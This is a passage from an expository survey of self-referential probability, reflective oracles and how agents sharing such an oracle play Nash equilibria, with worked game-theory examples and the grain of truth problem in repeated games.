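- At stage 3, "the agent is certain that P(the ball is blue) = 1/2" becomes true there as well.

"P(φ) ≥ a" becomes true in a world once the worlds where φ is already true have a total probability of at least a. It becomes false once the worlds where φ is already false have a total probability above 1 − a, since the probability of φ can then no longer reach a. Otherwise it stays open. A sentence that has become true or false in a world stays that way at later stages, so the process eventually reaches a fixed point, where another stage changes nothing.

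G is equivalent to the denial of "P(G) ≥ 1/2". G can become true at stage 1 only if it is already false in worlds with a total probability above 1/2, and it can become false only if it is already true in worlds with a total probability of at least 1/2. At stage 0 both totals are 0, so G stays open. Both totals are still 0 at the start of every later stage, so G is still open at the fixed point, where the agent has no exact probability for G, only the range from 0 to 1.

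Other sentences get narrower ranges. Before the agent learns anything about the ball, the probability of "the ball is blue, or it is red and G holds" lies between 1/3 and 2/3, because the sentence is true in the blue world, false in the yellow world and open in the red world.

The last step returns to ordinary logic by treating every open claim of the form "φ is true" or "P(φ) ≥ a" as false. "P(G) ≥ 1/2" is then false, so G holds in the final model, even though "G is true" is false there. Kripke's theory has the same awkward feature for the ordinary liar sentence.

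Introspection can be preserved because a claim can hold without being true. An unrestricted principle would require the agent to be certain that P(G) is not at least 1/2, and so to be certain of G. Campbell-Moore restates the principle with a truth predicate, so that if it is true that P(φ) is at least a, the agent is certain of it, and likewise if it is true that P(φ) is not at least a. For G, neither claim counts as true, so the agent need not be certain of either. The restated principle is consistent with the construction as long as the agent is certain, in every world, which probability measure it has there.

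One drawback is that even "G or not G" gets the range from 0 to 1, because G and "not G" are both undetermined. Her thesis also develops a version that represents the agent by a set of ordinary probability functions, all of which give "G or not G" probability 1.

Campbell-Moore's ranges also avoid an oddity of Christiano's logic if the measures on the worlds are countably additive. For the sentence that is true exactly when its probability is below 1, Christiano's agent is certain that this probability is at most 1 − 1/n for some whole number n, yet it gives that claim probability 0 for each particular n.

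### Exact probabilities without introspection

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, keep an exact probability for every sentence and give up introspection instead. "Typefree" means that P applies to all sentences, including those about P. Their minimal system, RKf, has these assumptions:

- The usual theory of the natural and rational numbers holds.
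- P is a function with values between 0 and 1.
- A purely mathematical sentence has probability 1 if and only if it holds.
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) − P(φ and ψ), and this is never less than P(φ) or P(ψ).
- P(not φ) = 1 − P(φ).
- If the system proves φ, then P(φ) = 1. This rule also covers sentences about P.

This system becomes inconsistent if one adds the introspection axiom: if P(φ) = 1, then P("P(φ) = 1") = 1. The inconsistency comes from the liar with threshold 1. With the axiom, the system can prove that the liar's probability is below 1, and therefore prove the liar itself. The last rule then gives the liar probability 1, which is a contradiction.

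That final step applies the rule about provable sentences to a sentence whose proof uses introspection, so it fails if introspection is true of the agent but not an axiom. Cieśliński and colleagues therefore note that their result does not rule out an agent that is in fact introspective. Such an agent would resemble Christiano's, which satisfies its reflection principle but cannot be certain of it.

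Other plausible additions also make RKf inconsistent. One is the axiom that an agent who is less than certain of something is certain that they are less than certain of it. No consistent extension of RKf can prove, as a general statement about itself, that whatever it proves has probability 1, even though it has that principle as a rule of inference.

### Beliefs in levels

Game theorists usually build beliefs up in levels. Players first have beliefs about basic facts such as payoffs, then beliefs about those facts together with other players' first-level beliefs, and so on. Zhou (2014), in *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces*, describes this explicit hierarchy as too complex to work with and uses a more compact representation that John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s. It consists of a set of states, each of which specifies the basic facts and each player's type, a probability measure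 over the states. These types determine all the levels of belief. In a Harsanyi type space, each player is also certain of their own type.

A model of Matching Pennies needs four states, one for each pair of moves. In each state, each player knows their own move and gives probability 1/2 to each of the opponent's. Matcher therefore gives probability 1/2 to Evader playing heads, Evader is certain that Matcher gives this probability, Matcher is certain that Evader is certain of this, and so on through every level.

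The matching formal language has an operator for "player i believes φ to degree at least r", which applies only to a sentence φ that is already built. No sentence can therefore be about the speaker's credence in that same sentence, and without this self-reference, introspection is safe. Zhou's axioms include introspection both for what a player believes to a given degree and for what the player does not, and they suffice to prove everything that holds in all Harsanyi type spaces. Zhou also shows that, with finitely many basic sentences and finitely many permitted degrees of belief, one player has only finitely many possible states of belief, but two players have as many as there are real numbers.

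Such a language can express complicated forecasts. One example in Campbell-Moore's thesis, originally from the *New Yorker*, gives a 70% chance that later in the evening the chance of rain will be 80%. But like other languages that exclude self-reference, it cannot state a generalisation such as "every tautology has probability 1" in a single sentence, and it cannot express G.

Levels keep paradoxical sentences out of the language, but a player can still face an opponent, such as Alice's boss, whose behaviour depends on her beliefs in the same paradoxical way. As Campbell-Moore notes, one can add the boss's rule as a premise: Alice gets the promotion if and only if she does not believe to degree at least 1/2 that she will. No Harsanyi type space can satisfy this premise in every state. Alice is certain of her own measure, so the premise rules out every probability she could give the promotion,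 just as exact self-knowledge ruled out every value of P(G).

### A liar for ideally rational credence

Alice would still face a paradox if she deferred to the ideally rational credence instead of relying on her own, as Schechter shows in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*. A natural principle of deference, due to Christensen, is that the rational credence in A, given that the rational credence in A is r, is r. Elga objected that learning what one's credence should have been is new evidence, which can move the credence away from r. Schechter therefore uses only the case where r is 0, because conditioning on something with positive probability cannot raise a credence from 0. In this case the principle amounts to the claim that the rational credence in "A, and the rational credence in A is 0" is 0.

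Let L be a sentence provably equivalent to "the rational credence in L is 0". By the principle, the rational credence in "L, and the rational credence in L is 0" is 0. Both halves are equivalent to L, so the rational credence in L is 0. But that is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. The rational credence in something proved is not 0, so we have a contradiction.

The argument uses neither proof by contradiction nor the law that every sentence is either true or not true, which are usually blamed for the liar paradox. Schechter considers five replies, all of which have drawbacks. Rejecting the principle comes close to giving up on rational reflection. Accepting the contradiction does not help with a companion argument that makes every claim certain. One can deny that L has a rational credence, as a follower of Kripke might, but L seems meaningful. A hierarchy of rational credences in Tarski's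 style leaves no single credence function that behaves normally on the whole language. The fifth reply is to deny that "L and L" is equivalent to L.

It is more tempting to reject the assumption that a conclusion still gets positive credence when its proof uses the reflection principle itself. Schechter replies that supporters of such principles regard them as something like conceptual truths, so they should be willing to use them in proofs. Christiano's probability function satisfies the principle about 0, but an agent with that function would not accept the reflection principle for its own credences. The function can therefore give L probability 0 although L is true. This position is consistent but uncomfortable for anyone who thinks that ideally rational agents accept the principles of rationality.

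### Publishing the forecast

Suppose Alice must publish a probability that she will be promoted, and her boss will promote her if and only if that probability is below 1/2. Under Caie's criterion, she would publish 1/2 for being promoted and 1 for not being promoted. This minimises her squared error, but anyone can sell her a bet on each outcome at those prices, collecting 1.5 in total and paying back exactly 1.

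On Campbell-Moore's semantics, Alice has no exact probability to publish. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, similarly argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment about the probabilistic liar. But if Alice suspends judgment, she does not have a credence of at least 1/2, so the boss promotes her. If she works this out and becomes confident that she will be promoted, she loses the promotion. Suspending judgment is therefore stable only while she draws no conclusions from having done so.

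Under RKf, Alice can give an exact figure as long as she is not certain of every fact about her own credences. People are often unsure what they believe, so this is a modest requirement for private opinions, but it is harder to meet once the figure is published. In a Harsanyi type space, she can model a boss whose rule she does not know, or one who responds differently, but she cannot model this boss while fully knowing the rule.

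When the boss responds to a figure Alice publishes, she can avoid the paradox without any of these theories, because that figure does not have to be her credence. She can publish 1/2 while being privately certain that she will not get the promotion. Her private credences are then coherent and correct, and she knows what they are. The paradox returns if honesty requires her to publish what she believes, or if the boss can inspect her beliefs directly, as Evader can inspect Matcher's when it has Matcher's source code.

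## Two agents that share a reflective oracle

In Christiano's logic, an agent's probability can fall exactly on the threshold for its decision, and the logic gives the agent no way to randomise there. But an agent choosing between two actions only needs to know which has the higher expected payoff, and if the payoffs are equal, either answer will do. In November 2014, Fallenstein used this idea to build a kind of truth predicate that compares two sentences instead of judging one.

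### A truth predicate for pairs of sentences

The predicate θ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of sentences φ and ψ that cannot both be true. For pairs that also meet a condition described below, the number must be 0 if φ is true and 1 if ψ is true. If neither is true, it can be any number from 0 to 1.

Suppose an agent is choosing between actions a and b. Let φ be "a has strictly higher expected utility than b", and let ψ be the reverse. The agent takes b with probability θ(φ, ψ) and otherwise takes a. If one action is better, the agent is certain to take it. If they are equally good, the agent may randomise without losing expected utility.

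Because the sentences can mention θ, some are versions of the liar sentence. Let φ be "θ(φ, ψ) is above 1/2" and ψ be "θ(φ, ψ) is below 1/2". If the value were above 1/2, φ would be true and the value would have to be 0. If the value were below 1/2, ψ would be true and the value would have to be 1. The value must therefore be exactly 1/2, where neither sentence is true and no requirement applies.

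If φ were instead "θ(φ, ψ) is at least 1/2", one of the two sentences would always be true and no value would be consistent. Fallenstein excludes such pairs by applying the rule about 0 and 1 only when φ and ψ are both open, a condition from topology. Call a complete list of the values of θ an assignment. A sentence is open if, whenever an assignment makes it true, so does every other assignment close enough to the first on some finite set of pairs. "Above 1/2" is open because a value such as 0.51 can change slightly and stay above 1/2, but "at least 1/2" is not, because any decrease from exactly 1/2 makes it false.

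This condition serves the same purpose in the fixed-point proof as open intervals do in Christiano's. The fixed point again comes from Kakutani's theorem. Here it is an assignment that gives the correct 0 or 1 to every eligible pair in which one sentence is true under that same assignment. The graph is closed because an open sentence that is true under the limit of a sequence of assignments is also true under the later members of the sequence. A sentence that is not open could be true under the limit but false under every member of the sequence.

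Changing the assignment does not affect the truth of a sentence of ordinary set theory, because such a sentence does not mention θ. The sentence and its negation are therefore both open, and θ always identifies the true one. θ gives weaker information about sentences that do mention it. A value of 1 shows that φ is not true, but it does not show that ψ is true, because both may be false.

The construction assumes a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinity so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. Christiano commented that he liked the model but feared few people could follow it in this form. He suggested using computer programs instead, an approach he had discussed with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked out with Jessica Taylor that April.

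### An oracle for the programs that consult it

The programs in the 2015 paper by Fallenstein and colleagues can toss coins with any rational probability of heads, and they can query an oracle O. A query consists of a program M and a rational number p. The oracle is reflective if it meets three conditions for every program M that is certain to stop and output 0 or 1:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, then O(M, p) returns 1.
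- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, then O(M, p) returns 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O(M, p) may return 0 or 1 at random, with any probabilities.

M may itself query O, and these are the probabilities of its outputs when it does. Separate calls to O are independent, even if they contain the same query, so the probability that O returns 1 fully describes its behaviour on each query. The definition has the same structure as θ, with "M outputs 1 with probability below p" as φ and "above p" as ψ.

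Suppose a machine M asks the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite. M queries O(M, 1/2) and outputs 1 if the answer is 0, and 0 if the answer is 1. Let x be the probability that the oracle returns 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to return 1 every time, and M would never output 1. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the oracle would have to return 0 every time, and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x is 1/2 and M outputs 1 half the time. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin.

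If M queries O(M, 0.7) instead, the same argument gives x = 0.3, and M outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The same two numbers appeared in Christiano's liar with threshold 0.7, but there they were degrees of belief about an infinitesimal difference, while here they are the frequencies of a random answer. An Evader with a reflective oracle can't exploit the tie by always playing tails when the probability is exactly 1/2, because it can never learn from the oracle that a probability is exactly 1/2.

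A program can use the oracle to estimate every probability to within any margin. It queries O(M, 1/2), then O(M, 1/4) or O(M, 3/4) depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval. In slides from July 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues use this search to build a program N that imitates M without running it. N tosses a fair coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer at the current threshold, which starts at 1/2. On tails, it queries the oracle, moves the threshold up or down depending on the answer, and tosses again.

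Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 1/4. At threshold 1/2 the oracle returns 0. N reaches threshold 1/4 with probability 1/2, and there the oracle may return 1 with any probability r. N stops there and outputs 1 with probability r/4. With probability 1/4 it continues past this threshold. If it then moves up, every later answer is 0, and if it moves down, every later answer is 1, which adds (1 − r)/4 to the probability that N outputs 1. The total is 1/4 for every r, so N matches M exactly.

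To prove that reflective oracles exist, Fallenstein and colleagues list two sets of numbers: the probability that the oracle returns 1 to each query, and the probability that each program outputs 1 from each state it can be in. The oracle's answers must be correct for the probabilities in the second set, except at ties. Each probability in the second set must equal the average of the probabilities after the program's next step, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If that step is a fair coin toss, the two outcomes have equal weight. If it is an oracle call, the oracle's probability of returning 1 supplies the weights. Each of these rules is continuous, so the graph is closed and Kakutani's theorem applies.

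The proof also covers programs that might run forever. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle treats it as outputting 1 with some probability between 0.3 and 0.5. *Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, 2015) extends the definition to programs that output a stream of bits instead of a single bit.

### An agent that makes a single query

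Fallenstein and colleagues represent an agent's model of its surroundings as a world program W, which runs everything in the environment, including the agent's own program A, and returns the outcome. If the agent is unsure about its world, W first picks one of the agent's hypotheses at random, according to the agent's probabilities, and runs it. In their simplest example, W returns $20 if A outputs 0 and $15 if A outputs 1.

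The agent follows causal decision theory, so it compares W(0) with W(1), the results of running the world with A's output replaced by 0 or by 1 and everything else unchanged. A utility function u maps each result to a rational number between 0 and 1. The agent could estimate the two expected utilities by running W many times, but W may contain other agents doing the same thing, and then none of the runs would finish.

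The solution is to describe the comparison as a program and ask the oracle about it. Let flip(q) be an instruction that returns 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The comparison machine is

E = flip((u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2),

where u(1) and u(0) are the utilities from one run of W(1) and one run of W(0). The difference between two utilities lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving gives a probability. Over many runs, E would return 1 more than half the time if action 1 had the higher expected utility, and less than half the time if action 0 did.

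The agent is then A = O(E, 1/2). In the example, let u be 1 for $20 and 0.75 for $15. E returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, which is below 1/2, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent gets $20. Unless the two actions have equal expected utility, the agent takes the one with the higher expected utility. With three or more actions, it compares the first two, then compares the better of them with the third, and so on.

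The agent calls the oracle once, on a description of E, and then stops without ever running E. Any other agent's world program can therefore include this agent without starting a loop of simulations inside simulations.

### Why the agents play Nash equilibria

Suppose the world contains several agents, each with its own utility function and comparison machine. Agent i's machine Eᵢ runs the world with agent i's action replaced and the other agents' programs unchanged. The agents' programs refer to one another, and we can again use Kleene's recursion theorem to write them.

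Let sᵢ be the probability that player i's query returns 1, which is also the probability that player i takes action 1. Eᵢ returns 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 gives player i a higher expected payoff, given how the others play. With a reflective oracle, sᵢ is therefore 1 if action 1 is better and 0 if action 0 is better, and it can take any value from 0 to 1 if the two are tied. These are the conditions for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player gives positive probability only to best replies. So the agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on their queries.

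Every equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs also arises from some reflective oracle. Given an equilibrium, we can fix the oracle's answers to the agents' queries at the equilibrium probabilities, because the existence theorem allows some answers to be fixed in advance and the rest solved for. The fixed answers are correct because each Eᵢ depends only on the other agents' actions, and each action is a best reply.

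Taylor, writing as jessicata in *Forum Digest* (2015), describes this as a one-to-one correspondence between reflective oracles and Nash equilibria. Fallenstein had earlier called it n-to-1, which is more accurate for whole oracles, because two oracles can produce the same play but differ in their answers about programs outside the game. The correspondence is one-to-one if we count only the answers to the agents' own queries.

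Fallenstein and colleagues also do the reverse, turning questions for an oracle into a game. Their method works for a finite set of queries whose programs ask only about one another and make a limited number of calls. For the machine that does the opposite of what the oracle returns, the game has three players. The main player's probability of playing 1 represents the probability that the oracle returns 1. The main player gets 1/2 for playing 0. For playing 1, it gets 1 if the second player plays 0 and nothing otherwise. The second player represents the machine's own call to the oracle, which is a separate random draw with the same probability. A third player plays a variant of Matching Pennies against the second, which forces the first two players to have the same probability of playing 1. In equilibrium, the main player plays 1 with probability 1/2. Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria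 can therefore find the oracle's answers for such a set of queries. *Distributed Cooperation* likewise notes that computing equilibria gives approximations to reflective oracles.

The result extends to games with many rounds. Wyeth and colleagues prove that programs with a reflective oracle can play an equilibrium of any computable game in which players act repeatedly and see only their own observations. These players choose optimally even after sequences of moves that have probability 0 in the equilibrium.

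### An uneven game of Matching Pennies

Every probability in ordinary Matching Pennies is 1/2, which makes it hard to see how much the oracle has to do. Suppose instead that player A gets 1 if both play heads, 1/3 if both play tails, and 0 otherwise. Player B gets 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. Let output 1 mean heads, and let a and b be the probabilities that A and B play heads.

A expects b from heads and (1 − b)/3 from tails. A's comparison machine therefore returns 1 with probability

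(b − (1 − b)/3 + 1)/2 = (2b + 1)/3,

which equals 1/2 when b = 1/4. B expects 1 − a from heads and a from tails, so B's machine returns 1 with probability (1 − a − a + 1)/2 = 1 − a, which equals 1/2 when a = 1/2.

| If B plays heads with probability | A's machine returns 1 with probability | So A plays | And B's best reply is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | tails | heads |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | either | either, if A plays heads half the time |
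| 1/2 | 2/3 | heads | tails |
| 1 | 1 | heads | tails |

If b is above 1/4, the oracle must make A play heads and then B play tails, so b is 0. If b is below 1/4, A plays tails and B plays heads, so b is 1. Both cases are contradictions, so b = 1/4. B randomises only if heads and tails give it the same expected payoff, so a = 1/2. Every reflective oracle must therefore return 1 to A's query with probability 1/2 and to B's with probability 1/4. A's expected payoff is 1/4 and B's is 1/2.

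Both comparison machines return 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so both queries are ties, yet the oracle has to answer them with different biases. If a fair coin settled every tie, B would play heads half the time. A's machine would then return 1 with probability 2/3, and A should always play heads. A's payoffs determine the correct bias for B. If A got 1/2 when both play tails, B would have to play heads with probability 1/3, even though B's own payoffs were unchanged.

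### Defection, and three ways to coordinate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma there is no tie to break. Dividing the payoffs by 5 puts them between 0 and 1. Output 1 means cooperate, and q is the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperation gives 3q/5 and defection gives (4q + 1)/5, so the comparison machine returns 1 with probability (4 − q)/10, which is at most 0.4. The oracle therefore returns 0 to both players, and both defect.

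Because they are causal agents, they defect even against an exact copy. Fallenstein confirmed this in the comments on the 2014 post and added that it was not meant as a desirable feature. *reflective oracles and superationality* soon raised the question of whether agents with these oracles could do better than Nash equilibrium. In one approach, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops, an agent predicts its own actions together with the rest of the world.

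In the coordination game, each player gets 2 if they meet at A and 1 if they meet at B. With these payoffs divided by 2 and output 1 meaning A, the comparison machine returns 1 with probability (3q + 1)/4, where q is the probability that the other player plays A. This is above 1/2 when q is above 1/3. The oracle can therefore return 1 to both players, 0 to both, or 1 to each with probability 1/3, which produces the game's three equilibria. In the third, the players go to different places in 4/9 of games.

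The agents have the same programs, payoffs and method of choosing in all three cases, and only the oracle differs. Fallenstein accepted this point in the same comments, writing that the choice of equilibrium "gets outsourced to the oracle".

### What the agents have to share

The oracle's answers need to be independent of one another as well as accurate. If the oracle gave every caller the same answer to the same query, B could submit A's query in the uneven game, see whether A was about to play heads or tails, and choose the other. A would get 0 every time and would do better to toss a coin of its own. With independent answers, B's copy of the query returns a random result unrelated to A's. Each agent can therefore predict the other's probabilities to any precision, but not which action the other will take when it randomises.

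The equilibrium result also requires each agent's world program to contain the others' real programs. Suppose B mistakenly believes that A gets 1, instead of 1/3, when both play tails. B then reasons about an ordinary game of Matching Pennies and plays heads with probability 1/2, expecting A to do the same. If A has B's real program, A's machine returns 1 with probability 2/3, so A always plays heads. A's expected payoff doubles to 1/2. B still gets 1/2, but would get 1 by always playing tails. The oracle answers every query correctly, but B's query contains the wrong program for A.

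Sharing one oracle matters more in some games than in others. If agents A and B had separate reflective oracles in the uneven game, nothing would change, because both oracles would have to give the same answers, 1/2 and 1/4. In the coordination game, the row player's oracle might return 1 to both players' queries while the column player's oracle returned 0 to both. Each oracle would be reflective, since each has to be right only about programs that consult it. But the row player would choose action A, the column player would choose action B, and both would get a payoff of 0.

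The results of Wyeth and colleagues depend on a shared oracle, an assumption they call critical and find hard to justify. They think it makes sense for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment. More speculatively, they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of one mind. These suggestions are plausible because each case has something that could make expectations agree, such as a shared history or design, whereas two programs written by strangers have neither.

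### Does this give game theory a foundation?

Fallenstein and colleagues present their result as a foundation for classical game theory. They object that the classical theory begins with a list of players, as though players were a special kind of object, when in the real world they are no more special than rocks or clouds. Instead of a list of players, each of their agents has a world program, and it evaluates an opponent inside that program by the same method it would use for the weather. Mixed strategies appear without any instruction to randomise, because each agent takes whichever action the oracle returns and the oracle answers randomly at ties.

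The objection is that this approach leaves the hard part of the problem to the oracle. Something has to set the bias of B's query to exactly 1/4, which is the solution of the game. In the coordination game, something also has to select one of three solutions and apply it to both players. The existence theorem shows that a device with these properties is logically possible. It does not describe how two agents would come to have one, and Fallenstein and colleagues themselves point out in the July 2015 slides that the real world does not contain reflective oracles.

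The theory therefore does not fully explain how players come to agree. It still shows that Matcher and Evader can have the same abilities and each other's source code, and both be right about each other, which was impossible when they were deterministic programs. But this consistency does not explain why anyone would play an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a player whose strategy is private to do so. A player of rock, paper, scissors who has seen an opponent usually choose rock might naturally choose paper, instead of randomising evenly as the classical theory expects. To address this, Wyeth and colleagues study players who learn about each other over many rounds, although those players still share an oracle.

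Another response is to choose among reflective oracles. *cooperative oracles introduction* observes that there are many of them, because the fixed-point procedure can have several fixed points. It proposes taking something like a Pareto optimum among these oracles. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. In the coordination game, this selects the oracle that makes both players choose A.

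The proposal has to specify whose payoffs count. Suppose a third program takes no part in the game but has a utility function that rises whenever the players do badly. Then every oracle is Pareto-optimal, because any improvement for the players makes the third program worse off. So the proposal should count only the payoffs of the participants in each game, which can be identified by tracing which programs' strategies and utilities depend on which others.

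The agents described here defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma whichever oracle they share, because mutual defection is their only fixed point. A well-chosen oracle can help agents that follow a different rule. Suppose each player uses the imitation program N to cooperate with exactly the same probability as the other. Any shared probability c is then consistent. Each player's expected payoff is 1 + 3c − c², which rises from 1 at c = 0 to 3 at c = 1, so the Pareto-optimal oracle makes both players cooperate with certainty. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for reaching a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in games with any finite number of players and moves.

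However, a small change to the matching rule can rule out cooperation. Suppose one player instead cooperates with a probability 0.01 lower than the other's, or never cooperates when the other's is below 0.01. The only consistent probability is then 0 for both, so both defect under every reflective oracle.

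## Players who learn each other's strategies by Bayesian updating

The agents that share a reflective oracle play an equilibrium only because each already has the others' real programs. In most games, players have to infer their opponents' strategies from the moves they observe. A Bayesian player starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the strategies its opponents might be using. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after every round and plays a best reply to them.

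In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that such players come to predict each other if each player's prior contains a grain of truth. In its simplest form, this condition means that the prior gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. The theorem needs only a weaker form, in which the prior gives positive probability to every set of infinite courses of play that has positive probability under the actual strategies. The players repeat the same game forever, and later rounds count for less. Each player knows its own payoffs and sees every move, but it need not know the other players' payoffs or assume that those players are rational.

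An ε-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. Under Kalai and Lehrer's condition, for every positive ε there is almost surely a round after which play closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that the same condition does not produce approximate equilibrium play when the game is long but finite.

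### From a small prior to good forecasts

Suppose Matcher gives Evader's actual strategy a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and spreads the rest over other strategies. Matcher's probability for any sequence of Evader's moves is then at least 2⁻²⁰ times the sequence's probability under Evader's actual strategy, because that strategy alone contributes this much to the total.

A forecaster's log loss in a round is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the move that occurred. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and 1 gives 0. The losses over all rounds add up to −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence. Matcher's total loss can therefore exceed that of someone who knew Evader's strategy from the start by at most 20 bits, which averages 0.02 bits a round over 1,000 rounds. If Evader's strategy is deterministic, Matcher can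 give the actual move a probability of 1/2 or less in at most 20 rounds, because each such round adds at least 1 bit of loss.

The bound allows the errors to occur at any time. An opponent that cooperates for a million rounds and then defects can surprise a player that had forecast almost perfectly until then. The forecasts also become accurate only for what actually happens. The economist John Nachbar emphasises in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) that a player can predict the whole course of play correctly and still be wrong about how its opponent would respond to a move that nobody makes.

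### A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Wyeth and colleagues illustrate the condition with an example from Kalai and Lehrer, in which both players use grim trigger strategies. The strategy gₜ cooperates through round t, or until either player defects if that happens sooner, and then defects in every later round. The strategy g∞ never defects first. Each player is sure that the other uses one of these strategies and gives every one of them positive probability.

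A best reply to these beliefs is always another grim trigger strategy. Once anyone has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the player should do the same. Until then, the player only has to decide whether to cooperate forever or for some number of rounds. Whatever the prior, either choice gives a strategy in the family.

Suppose the payoffs are as before (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for the cooperator) and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before. A player puts nearly all its prior probability on two strategies, g∞ with probability p and g₁₀ with probability 1 − p. If the player defects in round 10, just before g₁₀ would, it gets 5 and then 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 14 as valued at round 10. If it cooperates until the opponent defects, its total, valued the same way, is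 30 against g∞ and 11.1 against g₁₀. Cooperating is better when p is above about 0.15, and no other plan is better than both of these.

If both players have p = 0.5, they cooperate forever. If both have p = 0.1, they both defect from round 10. Each expected the other to cooperate in that round but had given g₉ a small positive probability. After seeing the other defect, each is certain that the other plays g₉. They then predict each other perfectly and play the equilibrium of permanent defection. Both outcomes fit Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, and only the priors determine which one the players reach.

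The small probabilities on the other strategies are essential. If the players had considered only g₁₀ and g∞, the best reply, g₉, would have been outside the set, and each player would have seen the other do something it had thought impossible. Adding g₉ would not be enough, because a player that thinks g₉ likely does best by playing g₈. This regress ends only because the family contains every gₜ, down to the strategy that defects from the first round.

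### Why a best reply tends to leave the class

The grain of truth problem is to find a class of strategies that is large enough to be interesting and contains the best replies to beliefs about the class. An announcement by the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) describes the usual difficulty as an endless version of the regress from g₁₀ to g₉ to g₈, in which each best reply added to the class creates a new best reply outside it.

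Two extreme classes avoid the regress, but neither is much use. A class that contains only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium includes its own best replies, but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies also includes its own best replies, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive probability. Nor can any forecaster learn to predict every strategy. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, describes an opponent that plays left whenever the forecaster gives left a probability of at most 1/2, and plays right otherwise, so the forecast is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round.

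A natural intermediate choice is the class of players who toss the same biased coin in every round. Suppose each player in Matching Pennies believes that the other does this and is unsure only about the bias. A player would gradually learn the bias of such an opponent's coin. But a player with this belief chooses heads or tails according to how often the opponent has played each so far, so it does not toss a fixed coin itself. Nachbar remarks that each player seems sure that it is more sophisticated than the other.

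The class of all strategies that ordinary programs can carry out has a similar problem. To mix these strategies, a program would have to list the programs that always produce a move without including any that run forever, which no program can do. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that adding a deterministic oracle only moves the problem to a higher level, because machines with the oracle can't compute the best mixture of what they can do.

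### Two impossibility results

In the published version of the 1996 paper, Nachbar (1997) proved that in many repeated games, players with sufficiently diverse beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not use. The theorem applies when neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any alternative) and both are impatient enough, although in some games, including Matching Pennies, it holds for any degree of patience.

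To be diverse in this sense, the class of strategies that the players take seriously must treat the players and their actions alike, must not depend on the payoffs, and must stay the same under trivial changes such as swapping heads and tails. It must not shrink when a player gets more actions. For every randomising strategy in the class, the class must also contain a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the randomising strategy gives positive probability.

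In Matching Pennies, if the class contains a deterministic strategy s for Matcher, then by symmetry it also contains a strategy for Evader that always plays the opposite of s. Matcher would lose every round against that strategy. If Matcher could learn to predict it, Matcher would eventually notice the losses and abandon s, so s would not be a best reply to Matcher's beliefs. Hence either Matcher cannot learn to predict every strategy in the class, or no deterministic strategy in the class is optimal for Matcher. The same holds for random strategies, because a random strategy is optimal only if the deterministic strategies it mixes are optimal too, and the class contains at least one of those.

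The first version left open whether players could avoid the result by both randomising and accepting a payoff slightly below the best available. *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, which Nachbar published in final form in 2005, shows that they cannot, and it replaces the original condition on the class with a weaker one. The theorems still allow rational players to predict each other, as players in a Nash equilibrium do, but Nachbar concludes that their beliefs must already be partly in equilibrium before they start to learn.

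*Impossibility of predicting* (Foster and Young, 2001) reaches a similar conclusion without restricting the class of strategies. It adds a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff in a game such as Matching Pennies, so that neither player knows the other's exact payoffs. A player that maximises its expected payoff will randomise only if heads and tails have exactly equal expected payoffs. This has probability 0, so the players do not randomise. But if a player that does not randomise becomes predictable, its opponent can exploit it. The players therefore almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to an equilibrium.

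### A class that contains its own best replies

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gave the first solution for a large class of strategies. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, corrected and extended it in 2025. The class consists of every strategy that a program can carry out if it can toss coins and consult a reflective oracle, the device that compares output probabilities and may answer at random when they are tied. All the players use the same oracle. The class contains all computable strategies, and the proof that it contains its own best replies has three steps.

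1. **Listing the strategies.** There is no need to exclude programs that may run forever, because the oracle divides the probability that they never stop between the possible moves. Every program therefore defines a strategy.
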